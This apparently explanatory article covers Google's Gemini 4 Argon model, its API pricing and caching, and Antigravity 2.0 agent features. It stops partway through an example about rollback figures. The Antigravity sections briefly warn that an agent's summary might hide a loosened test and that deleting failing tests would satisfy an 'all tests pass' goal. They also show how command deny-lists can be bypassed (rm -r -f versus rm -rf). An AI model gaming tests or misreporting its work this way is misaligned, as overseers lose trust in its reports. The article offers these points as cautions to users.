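# Gemini 4 Argon in Developer Platforms: Antigravity 2.0, GitLab Duo and AI Mode

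## What Gemini 4 Argon is and how it was released

Gemini 4 Argon is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text and other data to produce text in response to a user's input. Google announced it as the first model in the Gemini 4 family on 30 September 2026 and released it to developers, businesses and paying subscribers on 13 October. People could use it through Google's programming interface (the Gemini API), the coding tool Antigravity, the Gemini chat app and Google Search, and through other companies' products, such as the software-development platform GitLab.

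Google built Argon for long jobs with many steps. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2026), presented it as a model for real-world coding, knowledge work in large companies and cyber defence. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives law and finance as examples of the knowledge work. Before Argon, Google had not released a new flagship since the Gemini 3 series of November 2025, and in the meantime OpenAI had released GPT-6 and Anthropic had released newer versions of Claude.

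Argon accepts text, images, video, audio and PDF files but produces only text, according to Franzen (2026) in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*. This is not much of a handicap for a model meant to repair software or move data between applications, because computer commands and changes to a program are also text.

### Agents, tokens and long-running work

An agent is a model that works towards a goal in a loop, calling tools such as a terminal, an editor or a browser and reading the results. The model only writes a request for each call. An ordinary program around it, the host program, carries out the request and sends back the result.

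The host program and the model exchange tokens. A token is the unit of text that models read and write, and is often part of a word. Google bills customers by the token. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates one token with about four characters, and 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words.

To see how the loop runs, suppose a shop promises free delivery on orders above $50, but its website also waives the fee on orders of exactly $50. An automated test catches the mistake, and a programmer asks an agent to fix it. The token counts below are invented, but their proportions are realistic.

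1. The host program sends the model the programmer's request and a description of the available tools, 2,000 tokens in all. The model writes a 50-token command to run the tests. The host program runs them and receives 600 tokens of output, including the name of the failing test.
2. The host program sends the whole exchange so far, now 2,650 tokens. The model asks, in another 50 tokens, for the file that calculates delivery fees. The file is 3,000 tokens long.
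3. The model now reads 5,700 tokens. It finds the condition "50 or more" where the shop's rule requires "more than 50", and writes a 100-token edit. The editor confirms the change in 50 tokens.
4. The model reads 5,850 tokens and spends 50 on a command to run the tests again. They all pass, which takes 300 tokens to report.
5. The model reads 6,200 tokens and writes a 100-token summary for the programmer. It requests no further tool, so the loop ends.

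The finished exchange is 6,300 tokens long, but the model read 22,400 tokens because the host program resent the history at every step. The count excludes "thinking" tokens, the working notes a model writes before it answers, which can far exceed the answer in length. Resending the history costs little in a five-step repair but a lot in a job of several hundred steps, so Google's discount on text the model has already processed is important for anyone who runs agents.

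In long-running agentic work, an agent repeats the same loop many times over minutes, hours or days with little human input. Google's example is a job that Argon did overnight, without supervision, on an open-source project. Argon cut the time the software needed to prepare a session in memory by 40% and made its first-time loading 21% faster. Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), a summary of Google's release post, identifies the project as Google's Agent Development Kit, a set of tools for building agents.

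### What an output limit of 1 million tokens changes

The most conspicuous number in the September announcement was Argon's output limit. Kanchwala reports a limit of 1 million tokens per response, up from 64,000. By Google's rule of thumb, the old limit is roughly 38,000 to 51,000 English words, the length of a short novel, and the new one is at least 600,000.

A model that reaches its output limit has to stop, even if it hasn't finished. The host program can ask it to continue in a new response, but the model must then resume where it left off, which is hard in the middle of a long chain of reasoning or a half-translated program. Argon's higher limit lets it do much more reasoning and writing in a single response.

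Franzen, citing Google's documentation, puts the default output limit at 65,536 tokens, with longer output available beyond it. That is practically the old limit, so a developer who keeps the default gains no output length. *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese technology site DoNews, gives the exact maximum output as 1,048,576 tokens and adds that input, thinking and output share one window of that size. An agent that loads 700,000 tokens of source code therefore has about 350,000 left for everything else.

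The shared window probably constrains a typical agent more than the output limit does. Most tool requests are short, and no response in the delivery-fee example was longer than 100 tokens, but the history grows with every step. An agent that adds 5,000 tokens at each step will fill Argon's window after about 200 steps, and the host program must then discard or summarise some of the earlier material. The higher output limit helps most when a single response is very long, such as when the model rewrites a large body of code or works through a hard problem before acting.

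### From announcement to general release

On 30 September, almost nobody outside Google could use Gemini 4 Argon. The first users were vetted cybersecurity specialists in Google's Fairwind Program, and *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the special terms of their access. Google said that paying API customers and subscribers to Google AI Ultra, the more expensive of its two main consumer subscriptions, would get access next. It gave no date, and *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) notes that it said little more than "soon".

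Google said, according to Kanchwala, that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before their release while gradually expanding availability. It said it was releasing the model in phases so that it could use feedback from the first users to refine its safeguards. Google did not describe the release as dependent on official approval, so its account does not support one report's claim that wider API access was waiting on a government review. Reuters, in the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), mentions months of delays and a leadership shake-up at Google's DeepMind laboratory, but no review.

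On 13 October, after a 13-day wait, Kavukcuoglu (2026) published a second post titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, announcing access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Pro subscribers got the model in two products the same day, although Google had not named them among those next to get access.

### Who could use Argon on 13 October

Access depended on both the product and the subscription. Riley (2026) gives the US prices in *Gemini 4 Argon reaches Gemini app Pro and Ultra subscribers*, and the Newsroom America summary lists which customers could use the model and where.

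| Product | Who could use Argon on 13 October | US price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API, through AI Studio and Google's platform for businesses | Developers and businesses on the paid tier | By the token |
| Antigravity | Google AI Ultra subscribers only | From $99.99 a month |
| Gemini app | Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers | Pro $19.99 a month; Ultra from $99.99 |
| AI Mode in Google Search | Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers | Pro $19.99 a month; Ultra from $99.99 |

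AI Studio is Google's website for trying out models and building on them, and AI Mode is the part of Google Search that answers in conversation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026) and Oberoi's *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders* (2026) confirm that both Pro and Ultra subscribers had access in the app. Some Pro subscribers had to wait a little longer, as Google's plans page still described their roll-out as under way. Ultra also had higher usage limits for Argon.

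The sharpest division between subscribers was in Antigravity, the product closest to what Google had built the model for. For the first two days, programmers needed a subscription costing five times as much as Pro to use Argon there. On 15 October, Google began extending that access to Pro subscribers, Schoon (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is now rolling out to Google's Antigravity*. Google also invited scientists to apply for six months of free access to Antigravity's highest usage tier, with up to 10,000 places available.

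### Launch benchmarks

Among the scores Google published with the announcement, the most relevant to long tasks is from DeepSWE v1.1, which tests programming jobs that take many steps to finish. Argon scored 77.9%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 74.1%. The lead is under four points, and Google published the comparison as part of its own product launch.

Schenck says Argon's most pronounced win was perhaps on the Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of long legal assignments from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Kanchwala reports that Argon scored 51.3% on AutomationBench, from the workflow-automation company Zapier, so it had plenty of room to improve at that kind of work.

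Google also said on 13 October that Argon ranked first on the Vals Index, which measures how models perform in economically important fields such as finance, coding, law and tax. The index is a better measure of the range of professional work a model can do than of how well it handles long tasks, since a model can be good at tax questions and still fail at a job that takes all night.

Argon did much less well on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many different tests into one score and is run by an independent evaluator. Franzen reported on 28 October that Argon scored 50 on version 5.0 of the index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra, the two models it had beaten on DeepSWE.

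The results are compatible because DeepSWE covers one kind of work and the index covers many. A model tuned for long programming jobs can lead on the first and trail on the second. DeepSWE is more relevant to someone choosing a model to run coding agents, but the independent figures contradict the unqualified claim that Argon was the best model available in October.

### Argon and the models that followed it

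On 28 October, 15 days after Argon's general release, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which replaced Argon at the top of its range. Carbon scored 59 on the Artificial Analysis index and took first place. Google said its own teams had seen Carbon run for days. Franzen notes, however, that Carbon had a higher hallucination rate than Argon on a test of factual knowledge, meaning it more often presented false statements as fact.

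Most customers could not yet use Carbon. Google at first restricted it to selected cyber defenders, and at the start of November it was still in pre-release testing with them and the US government, according to Newsroom America's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, Genie 4 World Model* (2026). Argon remained the strongest Gemini model available to ordinary developers.

*Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the next release, a fast, inexpensive model for everyday work, on 12 November. According to *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks* (Rojas, 2026), Google placed Hydrogen below both Carbon and Argon, which it kept for deep reasoning over long tasks.

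That arrangement ended in less than a week, when Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) carries that date, and Impress Watch's *「Gemini 4 Neon」公開 Carbonに次ぐ性能で他社最上位に迫る新モデル* (2026) gives the same day, US time. The Impress Watch report ranks Neon second to Carbon and close to other companies' best models. Neon became available to API customers and to Pro and Ultra subscribers, and it replaced Argon in Antigravity. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) describes it as the middle model of the family, between Carbon and Hydrogen.

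Neon scores higher than Argon where scores for both are available. According to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026), an automated news summary, Neon reached 61 on the Artificial Analysis index and 56.3% on AutomationBench. Argon scored 50 and 51.3%. The gap on the index may somewhat overstate Neon's advantage, because its 61 comes from the "xhigh" setting, which has the model think more before answering. Carbon's 59 in October came from a lower setting, which explains how Neon can score higher and still rank behind Carbon.

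Google's comparison for Neon included GPT-6.2 Sol, a newer OpenAI model than the one it had used for Argon. Deccan Chronicle's *Google Introduces New Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* (2026) reports that Neon outperformed GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on most of the listed tests. There is no such comparison between Argon and GPT-6.2 Sol.

By December 2026, Google had a newer and apparently stronger model, Neon, alongside Argon. Neon's standard rates have also been a quarter lower per token than Argon's since Argon's introductory prices ended on 30 November. The long output that Google advertised for Argon in September no longer clearly distinguishes it from Neon. TrustList found two maximums for Neon on Google's model page, 64,000 tokens and 1 million, which look very much like a default limit and an extended one, as Argon has.

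## The Gemini API and AI Studio

The Gemini API lets a developer's own program send requests to Google's models and receive their answers. Antigravity, the Gemini app and AI Mode are finished products with a host program built in, whereas a developer who uses the API supplies the host program and pays Google for every token.

In AI Studio, developers test prompts, create API keys, and manage billing. Large companies can use the same models through Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which now includes the former Vertex AI services. According to Google's price page, the platform's extras include dedicated support, additional security and compliance features, volume discounts, and capacity reserved for a single customer.

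The consumer plans Google AI Pro and Ultra do not include API access (Puter, *Gemini API Pricing*, 2026), but subscribers get higher quotas in AI Studio.

### From a trial prompt to a running agent

Google offers Argon only on the API's paid tier. *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026), a guide by Morph, which sells software for choosing between models, suggests building a prototype on the free tier of Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper Google model, and paying later. The drawback is privacy, because Google uses free-tier content, but not paid-tier content, to improve its products.

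To use Argon, a developer sets up billing in AI Studio, where the minimum prepayment is $5. The developer can try a prompt in the browser, then move it into a program that calls the model as `gemini-4-argon` through the Interactions API. That API has been the default way to call Gemini models since June 2026. Google still supports the older method, `generateContent`, but considers it legacy.

To turn a program that gets one answer and stops into an agent, the developer adds tools and a loop that feeds their results back to the model. Google's *Interactions API* explains that Google's servers keep the history by default, so each call only has to refer to the previous one. A developer can switch this off and send the full history every time. Server storage simplifies the program, but the model reads the whole history either way, so all of it counts as input.

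A response that takes many minutes can outlast an ordinary network connection. For these cases, Google's overview of the interface describes background execution, in which Google's servers continue the work and store the result for the developer's program to collect. The program still has to run its own tools between responses.

Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, describes Managed Agents, a service in which Google runs the whole loop for the developer. A single request starts an agent that can write and run code, search the web and create files in a Linux environment on Google's servers. Developers can also start the agent on a schedule. They can store passwords and access keys outside its environment, and a proxy adds them to outgoing requests when needed. In August, Google's documentation listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as the agent's default model, so the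 service may not use Argon.

### Output and thinking settings

Argon limits responses to 65,536 tokens by default, and developers can raise this limit with `max_output_tokens`. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the limit covers both thinking tokens and the visible answer, and it is a hard cutoff that does not reduce how much the model thinks. If the model reaches the limit while still thinking, the developer gets a truncated or empty answer but still pays for the thinking.

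To save money, Google recommends lowering the thinking level instead. Gemini models adjust how much they think to the difficulty of the request, and the level shifts that amount up or down. The September edition of the guide, which predates Argon, lists low, medium and high for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's previous flagship, with high as the default. It recommends low levels for looking up facts and the maximum for advanced coding, mathematics and multi-step planning.

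Most of the work Google built Argon for belongs in that last group, but even a hard job has easy steps, such as reading a test log. The level applies to one call at a time, so a host program can lower it for the easy steps and then raise it again.

The output limit also affects the largest possible bill. On 2 October, before Argon's general release, Aleinikov (2026) warned in *Gemini 4 Argon on Vertex AI* that a single uncapped response could cost up to $10, and advised developers to set an explicit limit in every call to the model. At December's rates, the maximum is about $21. The warning applies mainly to programs that raise the default limit. With the default, the output of one response costs at most $1.31.

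Google Cloud normally charges only for requests that succeed, but since 13 November it has made an exception for Gemini 4 responses longer than 32,000 tokens. If one of these times out, the customer still pays for the tokens that can be retrieved. This is a good reason to run long responses in the background.

### Tools and rate limits

The API has built-in tools, including Google Search, a page fetcher and a code runner, and developers can also write their own. The first 5,000 Google Search queries each month are free, and further queries cost $14 per 1,000. All Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models share the free allowance.

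The model can make several search queries to answer one request, and Google charges for each. In Morph's example, an agent that makes 20,000 search requests a month at two queries each costs $490 a month for search, before token charges. Google does not charge for the search results as input, but it charges input rates for the text of pages the model fetches, according to Puter, and bills code execution as ordinary tokens.

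Google also sets rate limits on how much a customer can send in a given period. The limits vary by model and are higher on the paid tier than on the free one. A program that exceeds its limit gets a 429 error. Google recommends waiting before trying again, and waiting longer after each failed attempt.

A customer who has used up prepaid credit gets a different error, 402. Retrying won't help until someone adds credit, unless the customer has turned on automatic top-ups. An agent that works overnight should therefore pause after a 429 and alert a person after a 402.

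### Prices before and after 30 November

Google charges more for faster service. The rates below are in dollars per million tokens and come from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. Its standard rates match those Morph found on the Gemini API price page.

| Service | Token type | Until 30 November | From 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Input | $2.00 | $4.00 |
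| | Cached input | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| | Output, including thinking | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| Batch and Flex | Input | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| | Cached input | $0.05 | $0.10 |
| | Output, including thinking | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| Priority | Input | $3.60 | $7.20 |
| | Cached input | $0.18 | $0.36 |
| | Output, including thinking | $18.00 | $36.00 |

Batch is for large sets of requests whose answers can arrive later. It is a poor fit for an agent, which needs the result of one step before starting the next. Flex has the same discount but handles requests one by one, with slower responses, so it suits a job that can run overnight. Google Cloud customers who don't use the global service, for example because their data has to stay in one region, pay 10% more.

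Google announced the date of the increase when it opened Argon to developers on 13 October, as Riley reported. On 30 November, the last day of the introductory rates, Google Cloud's price list still showed the higher rates starting on 1 December. Barring an unlikely last-minute extension, Argon's standard price is now $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

That price may soon stop applying to some requests for Argon. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* lists a Google announcement of 1 December about upcoming model deprecations and "automatic routing for Argon". This most likely means Google will send requests for Argon to another model, as it did in October when it replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash with 3.8 Flash. Morph's guide says Google bills redirected requests for its older Gemini 2.5 models at the new model's rates. If Google does the same with Argon,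 requests sent to Gemini 4 Carbon will cost the same as now, and those sent to Neon will cost a quarter less.

### How prompt caching works

Prompt caching stores text the model has already processed, so that sending it again costs less. For each token, the model computes a set of internal values that depend only on that token and the ones before it. So if two prompts begin with the same 50,000 tokens, the values for those tokens are the same, and Google can reuse them.

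At Argon's current rates, the first two calls of an agent might go as follows.

1. The host program sends 50,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and source code. Google's servers process all of them, at a cost of 20 cents, and keep the computed values for a while.
2. The model asks for a test to be run. The host program runs it and adds the request and the result, 2,000 tokens in all, to the end of the history.
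3. The host program sends the history again, now 52,000 tokens long. Google's servers find that the first 50,000 match the stored prompt and reuse the values. These tokens cost 1 cent, and the 2,000 new ones cost 0.8 cents. Without caching, the same call would cost 20.8 cents.
4. Google's servers store the values for the longer history, ready for the next call.

The cache match runs from the first token to the first difference. A host program that puts the current time at the top of every prompt gets almost no benefit, because the model has to process everything after the time again. Editing the tool descriptions or deleting an old result from the middle of the history also forces the model to reprocess everything after the change. Developers should therefore put unchanging material first and add new material only at the end.

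Google offers two kinds of caching. With explicit caching, a developer creates a cache, sets how long to keep it and pays for storage, which costs $4.50 per million tokens per hour on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Implicit caching is automatic. Argon supports only implicit caching, so it has no storage fee, and Google Cloud's price list shows no charge for writing to the cache. Google removed explicit caching from its Interactions API guide in June (Tech Dev Notes, 2026).

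Developers have less control in exchange for this convenience, because they cannot guarantee that stored values will still be there for the next call. If an agent waits an hour for a slow test to finish, the developer may have to pay the full rate for the agent's whole history.

Argon's discount on cached input is 95%, compared with 90% on most other Gemini models. This is probably the most important number on the price list for a long-running agent, because the model rereads the history at each step, so total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the history grows by *k* tokens at each of *n* steps, the model reads *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total, of which only *k* × *n* are new.

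If an agent adds 5,000 tokens at each of 200 steps, the model reads 100.5 million tokens in total, but only 1 million of them are new. At current rates, the input costs $402 without caching and $23.90 if every repeated token comes from the cache.

Even then, $19.90 of the $23.90 goes to rereading old text, so shortening the history long before the window is full can be worthwhile. Google's own managed agent compacts its history at about 135,000 tokens, although its window holds a million. Compaction changes the beginning of the prompt, which makes the next call more expensive, but the shorter history makes every later call cheaper.

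### The cost of a 200-call job

Suppose an agent makes 200 calls of 100,000 input tokens each, 90% of them cached, and writes 500,000 output tokens in all. At standard rates, the job costs the following.

| | Tokens | Until 30 November | From 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 2 million | $4.00 | $8.00 |
| Cached input | 18 million | $1.80 | $3.60 |
| Output, including thinking | 500,000 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
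| **Total** | | **$10.80** | **$21.60** |
| Total without caching | | $45.00 | $90.00 |

Google doesn't charge for storing Argon's cache, and Argon's rates are the same at any prompt length. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, a prompt of more than 200,000 tokens doubles the input rate and raises the output rate by 50% for the entire request.

The total depends heavily on the share of input that comes from the cache. If that share falls from 90% to 50%, perhaps because the host program keeps editing old parts of the history, the job costs $52 at current rates. If a higher thinking level doubled the example's average of 2,500 output tokens per call, the bill would rise from $21.60 to $31.60. A customer who can accept slower responses could run the original job on Flex for $10.80, the same as the standard price in October.

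Since the increase, the example has been cheaper on Gemini 3.1 Pro than on Argon. It would cost $13.60 on 3.1 Pro if that model's cache matched as often and there were no storage fee. Puter's guide says 3.1 Pro is now cheaper for both input and output at any prompt length, but that is wrong for prompts above 200,000 tokens. At that length, new input costs $4 per million tokens on both models, and cached input costs twice as much on 3.1 Pro as on Argon.

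If each call in the example had 300,000 input tokens, again 90% cached, the job would cost $44.80 on Argon and $54.60 on 3.1 Pro. The comparison assumes that both models need the same number of calls and tokens, which is unlikely.

### Google's advice for long tasks

Google's changelog directs developers moving to Argon to the guide "What's new in Gemini 4 Argon", which covers API changes, pricing and migration. Some of the most useful advice for long engineering jobs is in the general API guides. It covers background execution and high thinking levels, but mainly explains how to preserve the model's reasoning between calls.

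When a Gemini model thinks, its response includes "thought blocks", which contain an encrypted record of its reasoning. If Google's servers store the conversation history, they handle these blocks automatically. If the host program manages the history itself, it must send back every block unchanged, even when trimming the history to save money, because the model needs the blocks to continue its reasoning.

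Google also recommends reading the summaries of the model's thinking, which developers can turn on, to find out why a task failed and improve the prompt. For jobs with long outputs, it suggests telling the model in the prompt to think less. Developers pay for all of the model's thinking, though they see only a summary.

Google's enterprise platform offers a "deferred" service tier for scheduling autonomous agents. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, the tier became generally available on 16 November and now works with agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit. It previously supported only Google's Deep Research agent.

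Aleinikov and Morph both recommend another way to save money, which is to send easy work to a cheaper model and keep the expensive one for hard work. This makes sense for separate jobs, but switching models within a job can cost more. A cache works for only one model, so the history has to be processed at the full rate when a second model is brought in halfway.

A single step on Gemini 3.8 Flash with a 100,000-token history and a 2,500-token answer costs about 8.4 cents at December's rates. The same step on Argon costs 7 cents when the history is already cached. A cheaper model saves more when the host program can give it a small, self-contained task with a short prompt.

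### Cost per finished task

Token prices do not show how much a completed job costs, because models use very different numbers of tokens for the same work. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), the independent evaluator behind the Intelligence Index, began publishing a cost per task for every model it tests. It divides the total cost of running the index by the number of tasks. It also reports how much of the input was cached and how that affected the cost.

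Artificial Analysis's figures are better evidence than the monthly estimates in price guides because they are based on the tokens each model actually used. Puter, for example, estimates that a chat application with 500 users would cost $150 a month on Argon, up from $75 before the increase, but it assumes a fixed number of tokens per message.

The average covers many kinds of test, so it is a limited guide for anyone planning long agent jobs. A long programming job can cost far more than a typical question. All of Argon's token rates doubled on 1 December, so any cost measured at the introductory prices needs doubling.

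The measure also divides by all tasks, including those the model failed. To get the cost per successful result, a developer has to divide again by the success rate. If the $21.60 job in the example succeeded 77.9% of the time, Argon's score on DeepSWE, each success would cost about $27.70, not counting the time a person spends identifying failed attempts.

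## Antigravity 2.0

Antigravity is Google's program for running agents that write software. The user describes a change, and an agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and tests the result in a web browser.

Google launched the first version of Antigravity, a code editor with built-in agents, alongside Gemini 3 in November 2025. Usage limits were a problem from the start. Çelebi (2025) reported in *Antigravity runs out of credits so fast developers are quitting immediately* that some early users had used up their free quota in 20 minutes.

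Version 2.0 followed on 19 May 2026, during Google's annual developer conference, I/O. *Google launches Antigravity 2.0 with an updated desktop app and CLI tool* (Mehta, 2026) describes a new desktop app, a command-line tool and a software kit for building custom workflows. Users of the app could run several agents at once and schedule tasks to run in the background.

The biggest change was to the screen for managing agents, which was part of the code editor in the first version. Google turned it into a separate app with no editor, as Copes (2026) explains in *The complete guide to Google Antigravity*, and has since put most of its effort into that app. mcp.directory's *Antigravity 2.0* (2026) quotes a user who thought Google had made the agent system the real product and compared the result to OpenAI's Codex app.

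The new design suits long jobs. Someone who starts a job and comes back three hours later needs a list of running jobs, a record of what each agent did and a place to approve the agents' requests, whereas an editor is better for someone who checks every line as it appears.

Argon became available in Antigravity five months after the release of version 2.0. Users select it from the model selector, which also offers Claude and GPT models, so Antigravity's popularity is weak evidence about Argon in particular.

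### The parts of Antigravity

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Desktop app | Starts and supervises agents and shows their work for review |
| Antigravity IDE | A code editor, based on Microsoft's VS Code, with an agent in a side panel |
| Command-line tool (`agy`) | Runs the same agent in a terminal |
| Browser agent | Opens the program under development in a browser and tests it |
| Automations | Run tasks on a schedule |
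| Subagents and agent teams | Divide a task among several agents |
| Remote Control | Lets the user manage a running session from any web browser |
| SDK | Lets developers build their own agents in Python |

The desktop app runs on macOS, Windows and Linux and has two layouts. The one for software engineers shows terminals and code changes. The "knowledge work" layout, for people who use agents for research and writing, hides them. Copes notes that both layouts run the same agents and models.

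The command-line tool is for programmers who prefer to work in a terminal. Google's *Accelerating Development with Antigravity CLI* describes it as a lightweight version of the same product that can reason in several steps, edit several files and call tools. One sign-in covers the app, the editor and the command-line tool on the same computer.

In all three, files are stored and commands run on the user's computer, but the model runs on remote servers. Antigravity sends the prompts and relevant code to Google, or to Anthropic if the user has chosen a Claude model. A company that doesn't allow its source code to leave its premises therefore can't use Antigravity in this form.

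Slash commands control how an agent works. `/plan` has it write a plan before editing anything, and `/goal` keeps it working until the task is finished. iMagazine's *Google prezentuje model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Polish account of the October launch, names `/goal` and multi-agent loops as the features that let Argon carry out programming tasks autonomously.

Antigravity 2.0 offers several ways to put more than one agent on a job. According to Google's *Boost deep reasoning (/boost)*, the `/boost` command uses several agents to reason about a complex problem, such as a bug that is hard to trace. The `/swarm` command, which Google still labels a preview, is for work that can be divided. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a group of named agents that split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board, while a verifier checks their output.

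Dividing a job among agents saves time and can save tokens. In the earlier 200-step example, a single agent read 100.5 million tokens. If four agents take 50 steps each, they read 25.5 million in total, and no agent's history exceeds 250,000 tokens.

The real saving is smaller, because the agents have to read some of the same files and each other's messages. It disappears if they misunderstand each other and have to redo the work. A team is most useful for jobs whose parts are mostly independent, such as translating 40 separate help pages.

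Google's documentation also covers extensions that bring Antigravity to other editors, including VS Code, the JetBrains editors, Eclipse and Xcode. Programmers who use Claude Code, Codex or Cursor can import their instructions and tool connections when they first open the desktop app.

### A long task from instruction to review

Suppose the online shop from the delivery-fee example wants to sell in euros as well as dollars. The job is invented, but it uses Antigravity's real features.

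The programmer opens the shop's project in the desktop app, types `/plan` and describes the job. Customers in the euro area should see prices and pay in euros, existing dollar orders must not change, and all the current tests must still pass. The last two conditions matter because the agent can check its work against them.

The agent searches the project for every place that handles a price. It then writes an implementation plan, which lists the files it intends to change and the tests it will add. In the plan, the agent proposes to convert dollar prices at the day's exchange rate. The shop's owners want to set euro prices by hand, so the programmer corrects the plan before any work starts. The correction takes a minute. If the programmer had found the mistake at the end, it could have wasted several hours of the agent's work and a large part of the week's quota.

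Three agents now split the work. One changes the database and price calculations, another the checkout pages, and the third the invoices and emails. Each has its own worktree, a separate working copy of the project, so they can't overwrite each other's edits.

The agents still have to agree on how the parts fit together. The first agent decides to store amounts in cents and posts this on the message board. Without that post, the third agent might print €1,999 on an invoice for €19.99.

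Each agent repeats the loop of reading, editing and testing. The invoice agent tries to install a package that formats currencies. The programmer hasn't approved such commands, so Antigravity pauses this agent and prompts the programmer for permission while the other two continue.

Remote Control, which Google added to Antigravity in August 2026, helps programmers who are away from their computers. According to AlternativeTo's *Antigravity adds Remote Control for browser-based management of agent sessions* (2026), the work continues on the original computer while the developer manages it from any web browser. Remote Control also sends notifications about task progress. The original computer has to stay switched on.

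When the three parts are ready, an agent combines them and runs all the tests. Two fail because they check for a dollar sign in a fixed place. The agent corrects the code and reruns the tests, which all pass.

The browser agent then opens a test version of the shop and fills a basket with €55 of goods. The shop waives the delivery fee because the program compares the number 55 with the $50 limit. No automated test covers this case, and nobody has told the agents what the limit in euros should be. Setting that limit is a business decision, so the agent asks the programmer.

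At the end, Antigravity presents a summary of the changes, called a walkthrough, along with screenshots and the edits themselves. The programmer should read the edits, because the model that did the work also wrote the summary. The summary might include the true statement that every test passed but omit that the agent had loosened one of them.

The programmer had to step in four times: to correct the plan, approve the package, set the delivery limit and review the result. A better instruction could have avoided the first and third. With `/goal`, the agent can work longer without interruption, but the stopping condition then needs more care. "All tests pass" is a poor goal by itself, because an agent can reach it by deleting failing tests.

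### What permissions an agent needs

Antigravity's settings let the user choose a middle ground between an agent that asks before every command and one that never asks. Having to ask every time prevents an agent from working through the night, but an agent that never has to ask can delete the wrong folder while nobody is watching.

According to *agent modes settings*, a copy of Google's documentation from May 2026, an agent can by default read and edit only the files in its current workspace and in Antigravity's application folder. The document also describes the settings for terminal commands. On "Auto", the agent decides whether a command needs approval. On "Turbo", it runs every command without asking, except those on a deny list. There is also an allow list for commands the user trusts.

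A change to the terminal setting applies only to new messages. If a programmer sees an agent running risky commands and switches from Turbo to Auto, the response in progress continues under the old setting unless the programmer stops the agent.

The lists also have gaps. On macOS, Linux and other Unix-type systems, an entry matches any command that begins with the same words. An entry for `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, therefore catches `rm -rf photos` but misses `rm -r -f photos`, which does the same thing. An allow entry for `git` covers the harmless `git status` but also `git push --force`, which can overwrite a colleague's work.

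Google later introduced more detailed rules. wiki.enola.dev's *Google Antigravity* (August 2026), a machine-written reference page, describes rules that name an action and its target, such as writing to a particular folder. Each rule allows the action, denies it or requires the agent to ask. If several rules apply, "deny" takes priority over "ask", and "ask" over "allow". A developer can therefore allow `git` in general and still require approval for `git push`.

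In *Antigravity CLI workspace permission vs. .env permission*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user posted settings that make the command-line tool always ask before it reads or edits certain files, even in a folder the agent can otherwise use. These include `.env` files, which often hold passwords and access keys, and files in the `.git` folder, which holds a project's history.

Antigravity also has a terminal sandbox, which restricts what running commands can access. This is a better defence than a list of forbidden commands because it doesn't depend on how the agent writes them. For the browser, users can list permitted and forbidden websites and give the agent its own Chrome profile, which keeps it out of the accounts they are signed in to.

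According to iMagazine, Google also configured Argon to require human confirmation before irreversible file operations, and a separate monitor analyses the agent's reasoning step by step. These safeguards are useful as a second layer, but the user's own rules are more predictable because a model can misjudge which operations are irreversible.

For the euro job, the agents have to read and edit the shop's project, run its tests and open a test version of the site. They don't need the live customer database, the real payment keys or permission to publish the finished code. If the agents have none of these, the programmer can safely approve most other actions in advance and leave them to work alone for longer.

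### Google's figures from its own engineers

Google's main evidence that Argon works well in Antigravity comes from its own software engineers. They used the two together and increased their "agentic code submissions" (agent-produced changes to the company's code) by more than 35%, while code rollbacks fell by nearly a third, according to Newsroom America's summary of the October launch post. A rollback undoes a change after it has been added to the codebase, usually because it broke something.

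The summary gives no baseline for the 35%. If the engineers previously used an older Gemini model in Antigravity, the figure would measure what Argon added, but if they used a different tool, it would measure the combined effect of the new model and the new tool.

The number of engineers, the length of the trial and any comparison group are also missing. If Google let volunteers try Argon first, they were probably its keenest users of agents and might have increased their submissions anyway. Antigravity also changes often. It had reached version 2.35.1 by the end of November, and improvements to the app could have contributed to the result.

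Even with a perfect baseline, agentic submissions could rise 35% without a 35% increase in work. An engineer who used to submit ten changes by hand and ten through an agent might now submit six or seven by hand and 13 or 14 through an agent. Agentic submissions would rise by about 35%, but the total would stay the same. Agents may also split their work into smaller changes, which raises the count without increasing the amount of work done.

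The rollback figure has two possible meanings that give quite different results. Suppose engineers made 1,000 agentic submissions before Argon and rolled back 30 of them.

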